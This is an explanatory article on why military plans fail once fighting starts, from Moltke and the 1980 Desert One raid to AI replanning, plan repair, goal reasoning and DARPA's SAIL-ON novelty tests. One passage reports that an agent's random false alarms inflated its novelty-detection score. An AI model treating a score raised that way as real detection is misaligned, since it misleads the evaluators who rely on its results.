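# Why military plans fail on contact, and how AI decision systems can adapt to unforeseen battlefield conditions

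## Why do military plans stop matching events once fighting starts?

In a military plan, a commander and staff decide before an operation who will move where, when, with what support, and for what purpose. Each decision rests on assumptions about the enemy, the ground, the weather and the planners' own equipment. Some of those assumptions turn out to be false, and others become false as the enemy reacts. Armies have argued for at least two centuries about how much to decide in advance and how much to leave to the people carrying out the plan.

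Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) decision systems, software that chooses or recommends actions, for part of this work. Examples include a program that reroutes aircraft, a trained controller that flies a drone, and a language model that drafts courses of action (candidate plans for a commander to pick from). Such software also works from assumptions. Its designers wrote some of these, and it learned others from training data. It can plan very fast and still produce plans that don't fit the actual war. Planning quickly, tolerating variation that the designers expected, and adapting to a change nobody expected are separate abilities, and evidence that a system has one is little evidence that it has the others.

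### What Moltke wrote

"No plan survives contact with the enemy" paraphrases Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71. In his 1871 essay "On Strategy", he wrote that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force (translated by Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell, quoted in the WIST quotation archive). He reasoned that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what will follow. The popular version drops "with any certainty", and so loses his point about how far ahead a plan is reliable. Garson (2012), in *There's an old saying*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, found an early English rendering that keeps the words about certainty, along with Moltke's criticism of the "uninitiated civilians" who think a campaign carries out a script.

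Moltke still thought planning was worthwhile. In a letter of January 1890, printed in Wilkinson's *The Brain of an Army*, he repeated that the plan of campaign changes after the first great collision. He also insisted that no country can improvise a general staff when war breaks out, and that the staff has to prepare long beforehand, in peacetime.

In *Plans That Survive First Contact*, US Army major Garrett (2000) also reads the sentence as a statement about probability. He cites figures from the National Training Center, where American units fight a practice enemy. Fewer than 31% of companies accomplished their mission, and 37% failed to carry out their plans adequately. Taken at face value, this means at least roughly a third of the companies carried out their plans adequately but still failed their mission.

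### Friction, and the loop

Plans fail partly for reasons that have nothing to do with the enemy. In *On War*, unfinished at his death in 1831, the Prussian general Clausewitz used the word friction for the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He asked the reader to imagine a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before night. The traveller finds no fresh horses at the next-to-last station, then meets hills and bad roads in the dark, and ends up grateful for a miserable room. Each of these obstacles is too minor for a planner to bother listing.

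Friction occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few points as in a machine, because an army consists of individuals and any one of them can cause a delay. Chance adds to the friction. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Clausewitz advised generals to know about friction, overcome it where possible, and not expect a precision that it rules out.

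Slack in the timetable absorbs a good deal of friction, but it helps less against an opponent who is watching and adjusting. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who turned to strategy in the 1970s, described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and each action changes what both sides observe next. Boyd put the most emphasis on orientation, the step in which people use experience, training, culture and new information to make sense of what they see, although the observe-orient-decide-act loop is usually taken to show that the faster side wins. Speed does matter, because a slow commander acts on a situation that has already changed, but a pilot who misunderstands the situation can go through the loop quickly and still make the wrong decision every time.

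### Leaving the method open

Armies have an organisational answer to this, which the US Army calls mission command. Army Times wrote in July 2026 that senior officers issue orders that leave subordinates as much freedom of action as possible, and subordinates use their initiative within the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end state. For example, a company commander whose orders only name a particular bridge is stuck if that bridge is down, but one who also knows that the purpose of crossing is to get the division's guns over the river by dawn can look for a ford.

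Adaptability is hard to measure. Nora Bensahel, who teaches strategy at Johns Hopkins, told the paper that readiness indicators "can't tell you anything about adaptability". The Pentagon counts deployable troops and working aircraft, but it has no comparable figure for how a unit will behave once its beliefs about the battle prove wrong. The remaining evidence is historical, and Garrett's monograph has a good case from 1944.

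The American VII Corps went into Normandy with a long, prescriptive order that, in Garrett's judgement, did not work. One of its divisions, the 9th Infantry, issued its first tactical order on 9 July. That order also failed, and four more over the next three days did not fix it. By September the corps could order a crossing of the Meuse, in Belgium, in two pages with two annexes and a map overlay. The 9th Infantry's own order was one page long and went out four hours before the attack, although it required the whole division to turn ninety degrees.

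The staffs did this by leaving the analysis out of the order. For days beforehand, intelligence officers at both headquarters had circulated reports on what the Germans were capable of doing. They mostly avoided predicting the most likely German move, because earlier predictions had left units unprepared when the enemy did something else. Since the units already had a shared understanding of the situation, the order only had to state the aim, allocate resources and define the relationships between units.

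Garrett chose units with stable leadership and a record of success, so the case can't show that short orders caused the success. These men had also developed drills and a common understanding over three months of continuous combat, and he notes that units with very high turnover often kept relying on detailed, prescriptive plans. Short orders may be a result of experience as much as a cause of success.

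### Desert One, April 1980

The attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran shows what a plan can cover and what it can miss. Iranian militants had seized the US embassy in November 1979. The planners intended to fly RH-53D helicopters nearly 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier Nimitz, at night and at low altitude, to a desert refuelling site code-named Desert One. C-130 transport aircraft would meet them there with fuel and the ground rescue force, which the helicopters would then carry to a hideout. The whole operation would spread over two nights.

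Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway reviewed the failure that summer, and their declassified findings appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). By mid-January the planners had settled on eight helicopters aboard the carrier, seven to launch, six at the Desert One refuelling site and five at the hideout. All eight launched. The Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* confirms that the plan itself set the minimum of six at Desert One.

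The State Department's *After Action Report* describes the events of the night of 24 April. About two hours into the flight, one helicopter crew got a warning of rotor blade failure, landed, confirmed the fault and abandoned the aircraft. About an hour later, the others flew through one cloud of suspended dust and into a larger, denser one. In the second cloud, another crew lost several flight and navigation instruments and turned back to the carrier. Six helicopters reached Desert One, between 50 and 85 minutes late. One had a failed hydraulic pump that nobody could replace before daylight. That left five, and President Carter agreed that the mission could not continue. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter collided with a C-130 and eight men died.

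The planners had considered both breakdowns and weather. They had studied eighteen months of fleet records for the RH-53D, and eight aircraft seemed to carry an acceptable risk. The helicopters would take off only if the forecast was clear enough to fly by sight, and they would turn back if they met weather that crews with night vision goggles could not safely get through. The plan also set six helicopters as the minimum for continuing, so nobody in the desert had to decide under pressure how many were enough.

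Nobody had defined or tested the minimum visibility the mission needed. The plan's weather annex did include a table showing how often suspended dust occurred, by place and month. But to preserve secrecy, the task force kept its weather specialists away from the aircrews and sent forecasts through an intelligence officer. The helicopter pilots told the reviewers that no one had warned them about the dust.

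Radio silence made things worse. The flight leader landed, reported the dust over a special radio and was ordered to continue. None of the other crews could hear the exchange. The commander who turned back was a few minutes from the edge of the dust. He later said he would have gone on if he had known the air was clear at Desert One.

Some arithmetic, with invented rates, shows why dust is a different sort of trouble from a broken pump. Suppose each helicopter has a 90% chance of arriving fit to continue, independently of the rest. The chance that at least six of eight do so is the sum of the chances of exactly six, seven and eight:

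28 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1 + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.96

A single dust cloud across the route could lower every helicopter's chance of getting through to 75% at the same time. With eight helicopters, the probability that enough get through would then be about 68%. Sending eleven would bring it back up to roughly 97%.

Holloway's group thought that a planner not constrained by secrecy would have asked for at least ten helicopters, eleven under the most likely assumptions, and up to twelve based on peacetime failure data. Spare aircraft therefore give some protection even against a cause of failure that nobody has considered, but they don't make up for lost time. The delay alone might have left too little of the night for the next leg, and the reviewers said that a larger force could not have guaranteed success. They also acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight.

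### Plans, policies and models of the world

AI researchers distinguish between plans and policies, and the Desert One mission had both. A *plan* is a sequence of actions chosen in advance to reach a goal: take off, follow this route, refuel, go on. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can represent. "Continue with six or more usable helicopters, otherwise withdraw" is a very simple policy. Policies seem more flexible than plans because they cover situations that haven't come up yet, but they can only respond to conditions the system represents. The helicopter rule, for example, depends on the number of usable helicopters and doesn't account for visibility.

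Human staffs and planning programs both rely on a *world model*, the planner's description of what exists, what actions do and how others behave. Any errors in the model carry over into the plan. A human staff keeps its model partly in annexes and partly in people's heads. A program's model may be an explicit list of conditions and effects, or it may be encoded in the millions of numbers inside a trained network, where it is much harder to inspect.

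*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions designers built or trained a system for and the conditions it encounters. Crews who practise over the deserts of the western United States and then fly over Iran experience a distribution shift, though many shifts do little harm.

*Novelty* is narrower. It is a change that breaks an assumption of the system or its designers, which an unlikely event they had allowed for does not do. A leaking hydraulic line is rare, but the planners carried spare helicopters against that sort of thing. The dust was a novelty to the pilots and an entry in a table to the weather team, so whether something counts as unforeseen depends on whose model one asks about. (Researchers also sort novelties by which part of the model they break.)

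An *adversarial shift* is a distribution shift that an opponent chooses because it hurts the system. The dust in the helicopters' way was weather, so it wasn't adversarial. But an enemy who had learned that the crews flew by sight would have looked for ways to blind them, and would have tried again after each failure.

### Bad luck, a wrong model, a stale goal

When events stop matching the plan, the right response depends on what went wrong. The cause may be bad luck, a possibility already included in the world model. The failed pump at Desert One is an example, since the planners knew that helicopters break down. The remedy is to hold reserves and then replan, which means computing a new plan from the current situation with the same world model. Changing the model after one such failure would usually be a mistake, because the model was sound.

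A plan can also fail because the model behind it is wrong, as the pilots' picture of the route was. Replanning does not fix this, because a new route based on the same false description will have the same fault. Someone has to make an observation that can contradict the model, and then correct it. Making that observation can carry risks. In 1980, a C-130 could have flown the route ahead of the helicopters to check the weather, but the task force decided against it because an extra aircraft might attract attention and compromise the mission's secrecy.

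Another option was to have C-130s lead the helicopters, since they had the navigation equipment the helicopters lacked. This did not depend on anyone knowing about dust. The Joint Chiefs of Staff review concluded that these pathfinders would most likely have brought the missing helicopter through, and would have helped in any unforeseen weather short of a major storm.

A plan's assumptions can become outdated well before any fighting. When Donald Rumsfeld and General Tommy Franks reviewed the American contingency plan for Iraq in November 2001, they found it largely unchanged from the 1991 war, despite an update in 1998. According to *All According to Plan* (Hammond, Dean and Delts, 2025), updating it took about sixteen months, and a major plan still takes 24 to 36 months from start to finish. Hammond, Dean and Delts all work on Army planning software and recommend such tools, so they have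 some interest in making the old process look slow. Better tools would help planners make updates faster, but someone would still have to notice that an assumption no longer holds.

A plan can also fail when its model is accurate and its actions are working, because success would no longer be worth anything. Suppose negotiators had secured the hostages' release while the helicopters were in the air. A flawless raid would then have endangered the people it was meant to save. By Garrett's test, a plan survives as long as its objective keeps its value for the overall goal. Moltke applied the same idea to a whole war in his letter to Wilkinson, where he wrote that a statesman's final demands will depend on whether the army has been winning. The remedy is a person who knows the intent and has the authority to drop the objective. Spare helicopters or a better weather model would not help. A planning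 program that holds only the objective cannot detect the problem, because it measures only progress toward that objective.

Telling these failures apart during an operation is difficult. At the invented 90% rate above, a group of eight helicopters would lose three or more about 4% of the time by luck alone. A commander who has just lost three can't tell from the count whether the night was unlucky or the assumed rate was wrong. In the real case, the reviewers blamed the abort on a combination of an unexpected failure rate and low visibility. One merit of the rule about six was that it applied whether the cause was luck or dust, so the commander didn't need to diagnose it. But the cautious option was also dangerous, since the eight deaths came during the withdrawal.

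## When is it enough to make a new plan during the mission?

Replanning during the mission is enough if the system notices trouble early enough and a decent plan still exists by then. Under those conditions, the system can set off with any reasonable plan and deal with bad luck as it comes up, because computers can often make a new plan in seconds.

### Noticing in time

Execution monitoring means checking, while a plan is running, that the conditions the rest of the plan needs still hold. Planning programs usually describe an action by what it requires and what it brings about. "Cross the bridge" requires a convoy at the near bank and a standing bridge, and it puts the convoy on the far bank. From descriptions like these, a program can work backwards from the goal, one step at a time:

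needed before a step = (needed after it − what the step supplies) + what the step requires

Working back to the present in this way gives a list of facts that must be true now for the remaining plan to work. For a convoy about to leave for a depot across a river, the list might include enough fuel, a standing bridge and an open road on the far side.

A simpler monitor that checked only the next action would let the convoy drive for an hour towards a bridge that a drone had already reported down, because the road to the bridge is still passable. A monitor that reacted to every departure from the forecast would halt the convoy when the wind changed. With the full list, the program reacts to the loss of the bridge and ignores the wind. Once the convoy has crossed, the program stops checking the bridge too.

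The idea goes back to the early 1970s, when the robot planning system STRIPS had a monitor called PLANEX. If the robot's situation no longer matched the plan and repeating part of the plan would not fix it, STRIPS searched for actions that would return the robot to a point where it could resume the old plan. Such a monitor can check only facts that someone has represented and a sensor reports. At Desert One, nobody had defined the minimum visibility, so a monitor could not have checked for it.

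### The convoy and the bridge

Suppose the convoy has two roads to choose from. The short one crosses the bridge and takes 2 hours if the bridge is standing, which has a probability of 0.6. If the bridge is down, the convoy turns back and takes the long road, and the whole trip takes 7 hours. Taking the long road from the start takes 5. Trying the bridge therefore averages

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.0 hours

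which beats the long road by an hour. Nobody has to prepare a second plan before leaving. If the bridge turns out to be down, the convoy can work out the rest from there.

Now suppose the convoy can't turn back, perhaps because the trucks carry too little fuel. Trying the bridge then fails 40% of the time, while the long road always works. A faster computer would not help a convoy stranded at a broken bridge, because no workable plan remains. A deadline can have the same effect as a fuel shortage. If the depot needs its supplies within six hours, the seven-hour trip fails even though the trucks arrive.

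A simple replanner doesn't do the calculation above. It takes whichever road is shortest if things go well and waits to see what happens. In the forgiving version of the problem this gives the right answer, but only because 0.6 is high enough. If the chance were 0.3, trying the bridge would average 5.5 hours and the replanner would still head for it. (How far to trust a figure like 0.6 in the first place is a separate problem.)

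### The strawman that won

In 2004 an international planning conference held its first competition for problems in which actions have uncertain results. Programs connected to a server that simulated the world, and had fifteen minutes to make up to thirty attempts at each problem. Most entrants used the probabilities of different results to plan, but the winner, FF-Replan, ignored them.

Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) gave the first technical description of the planning program FF-Replan and admitted its "strawman nature". The program first rewrites the problem so that every action has one certain result. It then passes the rewritten problem to FF, an existing fast planner for problems without chance, which returns a fixed sequence of actions. FF-Replan follows this sequence until something unexpected happens, then calls FF again on the same rewritten problem, starting from the new situation.

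The version that won in 2004 did the rewriting by keeping only the most likely result of each action, so in the convoy problem it would always assume the bridge was standing. A later version turned every possible result into a separate action. Its planner would have one action for driving up and finding the bridge intact and another for driving up and finding it gone, and it would pick the first as if it could choose whether the bridge was standing.

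The later version did better, although its approach sounds worse. In one of the 2004 problems, a traveller had to finish each journey by repeating an action that very rarely succeeded until it did. The most likely result of the action was that nothing happened. The winning version kept only that result, so its rewritten problem had no solution and it failed all thirty tries. The later version, which the researchers ran on the competition problems afterwards, succeeded every time.

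The scores help explain the win. Fourteen of the twenty problems in the results involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. A failed action in these might drop a block on the table or send a truck to the wrong city, but the program could try again. The winning version of FF-Replan reached the goal on every try in twelve of the fourteen. It did much worse on a driving problem with two routes, only one of which had spare tyres along it, where a flat tyre with no spare ended the run. It succeeded in 7 of 30 tries, while another entrant succeeded in all 30.

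FF-Replan did not enter the second competition in 2006, but its designers ran the later version on those problems. It had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine types of problem, including some in which a mistake could be fatal. Yoon and colleagues were suspicious of this result and found that many of the tyre problems did not need a careful choice of route. On those that did, FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky. They concluded that most of the competition problems had not tested the full difficulty of planning when outcomes depend on chance, and suggested that future organisers use a replanner to help pick problems on which replanning does badly.

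### When replanning has to lose

Some people took the result to suggest that fast replanning might make planning with probabilities unnecessary. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, replied by working out which problems would defeat a replanner that discards probabilities, and called them "probabilistically interesting". A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), restates their conditions in ordinary language. The problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which path it ends up on. It must also have a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach, that the planner could make less likely by choosing differently. The planner must face that choice while either option might still lead to the goal.

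The convoy that can turn back fails this test because it has no dead end. The convoy that can't turn back meets every condition.

Thiébaux and Little wrote an even smaller example in a problem file for the 2008 competition. Someone is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. People nearby will certainly put it back if asked. Climbing down without it carries a 0.4 chance of a fatal fall in the code, though the odds are 50-50 in the story above it. Both versions of FF-Replan would climb down without the ladder, because that takes one action, while calling for help and then using the ladder takes two.

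A partial fix is for the rewriting to give each possible result a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so that the plan with the lowest total penalty is the single path most likely to go as written. Climbing alone then has a penalty of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and calling for help has none, so the planner calls for help. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* notes that this solves the roof problem but remains suboptimal on many others. One reason is that the rule ignores the chance to recover. It counts a missing bridge as a failure even when the convoy can turn back, so it still picks the long road, which takes an hour longer on average.

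The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Yoon and colleagues acknowledged that FF-Replan does not explicitly try to avoid dead ends. They also argued that in many real problems the desired outcome is the likely one, so a planner that assumes good luck will often do well. The dispute is therefore largely about how often real problems contain avoidable dead ends. In war they seem common. A force can't recover burnt fuel, fired missiles or lost surprise during a mission, so a replanner's results on block-stacking problems are a poor guide to how well it would handle a raid.

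Replanning can also lead to unnecessary actions where no dead end exists. In the 2006 block problems, FF-Replan averaged about 73 actions on its successful runs, compared with 37 for a competitor that solved every problem. Later replanners improve their first solution as time allows, but Schmalz, in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, says that current ones can't guarantee their solution will reach the goal.

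### Branches and short horizons

A branching plan sets some responses before departure, such as what the convoy should do if it reaches the bridge and finds it down. Planners have to follow each branch to its end, so they can find dead ends while there is still time to avoid them. The convoy's staff would see that a downed bridge would leave the trucks stranded without enough fuel to return, and would either choose the long road or load more fuel. If they replanned only once the convoy reached the river, it would be too late to load more fuel.

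Branches also show when information is worth paying for. Suppose a scout can check the bridge in an hour while the convoy waits at the start. The trip then averages

1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.2 hours

and never fails, even if the convoy can't turn back. That beats the long road by 48 minutes. FF-Replan would never send the scout, because in its version of the problem the bridge is standing whenever that is convenient, and looking only adds an hour.

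Ten separate yes-or-no surprises can combine in 1,024 ways, so a staff that tried to write a branch for each combination would run out of time before the operation. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, compares replanning with writing conditions into the plan, using a rover whose wheels slip and whose instruments fail. It lists processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as the drawbacks of replanning, and describes plans with conditions in them as "very difficult". A sensible compromise is to write branches only for surprises that would leave too little time or too few supplies for a new plan, and to replan for the rest. The rule about six helicopters at Desert One was a branch of this kind.

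Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, replans after every step instead of waiting for a monitor to report trouble. The system plans a limited distance ahead, carries out only the first step, checks where it has ended up, and plans again. This suits aircraft and vehicles, because gusts and slipping wheels cause small errors that would add up if the system followed a long plan without correcting it.

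Replanning during the mission is limited by how far ahead the system looks. Suppose the convoy reaches a fork an hour before the bridge, and its planner looks only thirty minutes ahead. Both roads will appear open, so the planner will have no reason to avoid the one that might strand the convoy unless it has been given a good estimate of what lies further on. Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five possible moves at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly ten million sequences of ten. Designers can avoid searching most of these, but the growth still limits how far ahead a system can look in the time it has, and an aircraft has to keep flying while its computer plans.

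### Keeping most of the old plan

So far we have considered the convoy on its own. In a real operation, an escort would be waiting for it at a junction, an air defence unit would be covering the river at a set time, and someone at the depot would have cleared space for the trucks. A new plan that saves the convoy twenty minutes could disrupt all of these arrangements.

Plan repair changes the existing plan to fit the new situation. If the bridge is down, a repair might send the convoy to a ford upstream and leave the escort, the junction and the depot unchanged. Replanning from scratch ignores the old plan, so it might produce a quite different one that is no better.

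Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued for repairing the old plan rather than replanning from scratch. They considered stability, meaning how close the new plan stays to the old one, valuable in its own right. It can be measured by counting the actions that appear in one plan but not the other. They built a repair method on an existing planner called LPG and found that it produced more stable plans than replanning did, and could produce them more efficiently. A program that keeps most of the old plan has less left to work out. FF-Replan, by contrast, reused none of its earlier planning, and Yoon and colleagues gave this as one reason it was slow on the larger block problems.

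Later researchers have mostly accepted this. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* says repair often works much better than starting again, and presents what it calls the first method that guarantees the smallest possible change to the original plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) covers planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. It restates the 2006 finding and gives military operations as an example of where outside events or the actions of others cause plans to fail.

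Repairing a plan isn't always faster, however. In the worst case, it takes as much work as making a new one, and a system designed to change as little as possible can keep a plan that no longer makes sense. If the enemy has taken the depot, a small change to the route isn't enough. Counting changed actions is also a crude way to measure disruption. Patrón and Birch proposed a more refined measure in *Plan proximity*, but a commander may care more about how many people have to be told of the change. Under radio silence, as at Desert One, even one altered instruction could be hard to pass on. Repair makes most sense when many people share the plan and communication is poor. Keeping the plan stable may matter very little for a lone drone with its own computer.

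### Changing the goal

Replanning and repair both keep the goal, whereas goal reasoning lets a system drop or replace it. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes the usual design, goal-driven autonomy, before arguing against it. One component compares what the system observes with what it expected. When these differ, another proposes a cause, using the system's information about its environment. This explanation may lead to a new goal, and a final component decides which of the current goals comes first.

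Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced this design in 2010 with an agent called ARTUE, which they tested in a naval simulator. In one scenario, ARTUE's ship starts with the goal of identifying nearby vessels, and then a previously unknown submarine attacks it. A replanner would look for another way to identify the vessels, whereas ARTUE adds the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. In another scenario, ARTUE starts with a cargo run, then switches to seeking shelter when a storm develops and to a rescue when a ship starts to sink.

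Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues (2017), in *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat*, applied the approach to air combat. Their agent, the Tactical Battle Manager, flies an uncrewed aircraft against opponents too far away to see, in a high-fidelity simulator with aircraft models based on the F-16. Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the opponent's intentions. If the agent plans an attack assuming that an enemy jet will keep closing, and the jet turns away, it may be retreating or drawing the agent towards a second aircraft. Each case needs a different response. The Tactical Battle Manager therefore combines goal reasoning and planning with components that recognise the opponent's behaviour, predict what will happen next and detect when events depart from the prediction.

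The agent did significantly better than one following a script written by experts. When Floyd and colleagues removed parts of the agent in an ablation study, the results indicated that it needed all of them to perform at its best. This is decent evidence that the parts work together, but weaker evidence of adaptability, because a script covers only the situations its writers thought of, and beating one in a simulator doesn't show how the agent would handle a kind of opponent its own designers had missed.

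McKenney and Ruml have a good objection to concluding from an ablation that an agent needs the component that was removed. They were discussing ARTUE, which also did worse without its goal-reasoning component, but the objection applies to the air-combat agent too. They point out that an engine stops if someone removes its carburettor, but this doesn't prove that engines need carburettors, since fuel injection might do the job better. They think a good enough planner makes separate goal reasoning unnecessary. They propose expressing everything the agent should take into account as costs and having it minimise the total.

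The test used a seven-by-seven grid where a navy ship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. The agent loses 1 point for moving, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship and 80 for the loss of one. The planner generates thirty possible arrangements of the submarines that fit the observations so far. For each move the ship could make, it plans five steps ahead in every arrangement and averages the points lost. Then it makes the move with the lowest average loss and starts again. This is receding-horizon control with guesses about the hidden submarines.

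Across 200 random worlds, the planner's ship performed better than ships that patrolled a fixed circuit or moved to protect a cargo ship after an attack. Only a version that could see every submarine did better. The planner's ship also began to patrol without being programmed to, and the planner still worked when its model of how the submarines chose their targets was slightly wrong.

The experiment doesn't settle the main dispute, though. McKenney and Ruml write that their method works just as well as goal-driven autonomy, but they didn't test a goal-driven agent. The world in the test also didn't change while the planner worked, which an air-combat agent can't count on.

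Both approaches depend heavily on what their designers wrote down. ARTUE gets its new goals from hand-written rules and ranks them by fixed levels of urgency, while the navy planner weighs only the drawbacks on its list. Neither would call off a rescue after the hostages were released unless its designers had included that event.

### The same model, the same mistake

Suppose the bridge is standing but too weak for loaded trucks, and the convoy's world model treats any standing bridge as crossable. The first truck starts over, the deck begins to give way, and the driver reverses off. The monitor correctly reports that the truck should be on the far bank and isn't. The replanner then uses the same model to find the fastest route from the near bank, and that route crosses the same bridge.

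The planner will produce the same plan next time. Planning more often only makes the convoy try again sooner, and a repair that keeps most of the plan will keep the bridge crossing. Goal reasoning might help if the system's possible explanations included "bridge too weak", but the fault here is that they don't. Yoon and colleagues suggested making FF-Replan able to break out of loops, which would at least stop the convoy from trying to cross forever.

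But a program can't treat every repeated failure as a sign of a bad model. In the 2004 travel problem, the right choice was to repeat an action that had just failed, perhaps many times, because the model correctly predicted that it would eventually work. At the weak bridge, the model is wrong, and someone or something has to correct its description of the bridge before a new plan can get the trucks across the river.

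## Can a planning system discover that its world model is wrong and correct it?

Planning programs have found and corrected errors in their world models in simulators, mostly when their designers had made the faulty part of the model adjustable and a single failure didn't end the game. There is much less evidence that they can do so outside those conditions.

At the weak bridge, the convoy's program has one useful piece of evidence, a truck that is not where the model predicted. Model repair means changing the world model so that it explains an observation like this. If the model includes a weight limit for the bridge, the program can lower that limit until the model predicts what happened. An ordinary replanner using the corrected model will then choose the long road.

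Knowing which part of the world model to change is hard. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that starts veering to the right. A cross current or a misaligned propeller could be the cause, and each calls for a different correction. Langley divides the task into monitoring (comparing observations with expectations), diagnosis (proposing causes and choosing among them) and repair. He assumes that the change lasts long enough to be worth learning about and that the agent gets only limited experience of it. The second assumption rules out learning from scratch by trial and error, which can take millions of attempts.

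### A blind test for surprises

The largest attempt to build agents that can detect and correct errors in their world models was Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded from 2019 to 2023. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator gave the example of a chess game in which someone changes the rules partway through, so that rooks move like bishops. A program would have to notice the change, work out what it was, adapt its response and update its model.

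Before DARPA's SAIL-ON program, the people who built an agent had often built its test as well, so they knew what surprises it would face. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), DARPA picked ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups. It also required every agent to work in several domains, including Monopoly, Minecraft, the shooting game Doom and a clone of Angry Birds. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes GNOME, a Monopoly simulator designed for this arrangement, in which one team introduces changes to the game and other teams build the players.

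*OpenMIND*, a set of slides by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues about one of the agents, explains that the simulator developers gave the agent teams a few sample novelties of different types but kept the ones used for scoring secret. The teams therefore knew roughly what kinds of change to expect.

The programme settled on eight types. Holder and colleagues illustrate them with chess, and *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) gives military examples.

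| Type of novelty | In chess | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains extra columns | A site appears that nobody may fire on |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | An enemy missile has a longer range |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | A missile site becomes mobile |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | A target is unexpectedly hard to destroy |
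| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs one of your own | Radios work over a different distance |
| Environments | Every third turn, all pieces slide forward a square | Weather changes how fast forces move |
| Goals | To win, capture one piece of each type | Enemy aircraft patrol a different area |
| Events | Captured pieces come back after a delay | A new, advanced enemy aircraft appears |

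Chao and colleagues also use historical examples: for agents, the Soviet missile that shot down an American U-2 spy plane thought to be out of reach, and for environments, the dust that the helicopters met on the way to Desert One.

### Two scores

In a SAIL-ON trial, an agent plays a long series of games. At some point the evaluators introduce a change without announcing it. A second agent, the baseline, plays the same series. It is a strong player with no machinery for handling novelty, and the evaluators use it to judge how much damage the change does. The two main scores are

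reaction score = agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline's performance before it

improvement score = agent's performance after ÷ (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

SAIL-ON calls these novelty reaction performance and performance task improvement. Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 40% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. The reaction score is 60/80 = 0.75, so the agent wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. The improvement score is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.60. An improvement score above 0.5 means the agent did better than the baseline after the change.

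The improvement score is useless for comparing agents when the baseline wins no games. An agent that wins 60% of its games then scores 60/(60 + 0) = 1, and so does an agent that wins 5%. Neither formula shows how an agent got its score, so one that the change never affected can score as well as one that noticed the change and adapted.

Evaluators scored detection separately, counting a trial as correctly detected if the agent raised the alarm only after the change had arrived. Musliner and colleagues found that false alarms could improve their score under this rule. When they removed a partly random alarm from their Angry Birds player, it gave fewer false alarms, but its share of correctly detected trials also fell. Presumably some of the random alarms had happened to go off after the change and counted as successes.

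### Adapting without understanding

Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it had detected the change. Some agents carried on because their methods had never relied on the detail that changed, just as a weak bridge doesn't affect a convoy that always takes the long road around it. Detection also uses time and computing power that the agent could spend on the task.

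The agent teams developed ways to work out what kind of change had occurred, and DARPA required this in the last phase, but doing so did not significantly improve adaptation. The finding carries some weight because Holder's co-authors include Senator, who had listed characterising the change as the second thing an AI system must do, and Langley, who had made diagnosis a necessary part of an agent.

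The OpenMIND agent can adapt to a problem without explaining it. If it repeatedly fails to break a particular block in Minecraft, it stops trying. If it finds that chopping takes less effort with an axe, it prefers the axe. When it detects nothing unusual and its usual plan has run out, it tries almost anything, such as shooting at random objects. Musliner and colleagues concluded that such very general tactics were practical and effective, and that a little randomness would get an agent past some obstacles it had never detected.

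These tactics are much less attractive when a failed attempt causes serious losses. A convoy might lose a truck on the first try, whereas an agent in a game can hit a block twenty times before giving up on it.

The firewall also made the results hard for outside reviewers to verify, because the evaluators hid their novelties and the methods for generating them. Nobody found a way to predict how difficult a change would be, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. A good score on one set of novelties is therefore only a rough guide to performance on the next.

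### The missile with the longer reach

HYDRA, another SAIL-ON agent, repairs an explicit model. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes its general design and tests in three games. HYDRA uses PDDL+, a planning language that can describe the agent's own actions as well as events and continuous processes that happen whether the agent acts or not. In the Angry Birds model, for example, a process covers the bird's flight and an event covers its collision with a block. If gravity changes, HYDRA can correct the flight process without changing the collision event. This takes fewer observations than a trained network would need to learn a new policy.

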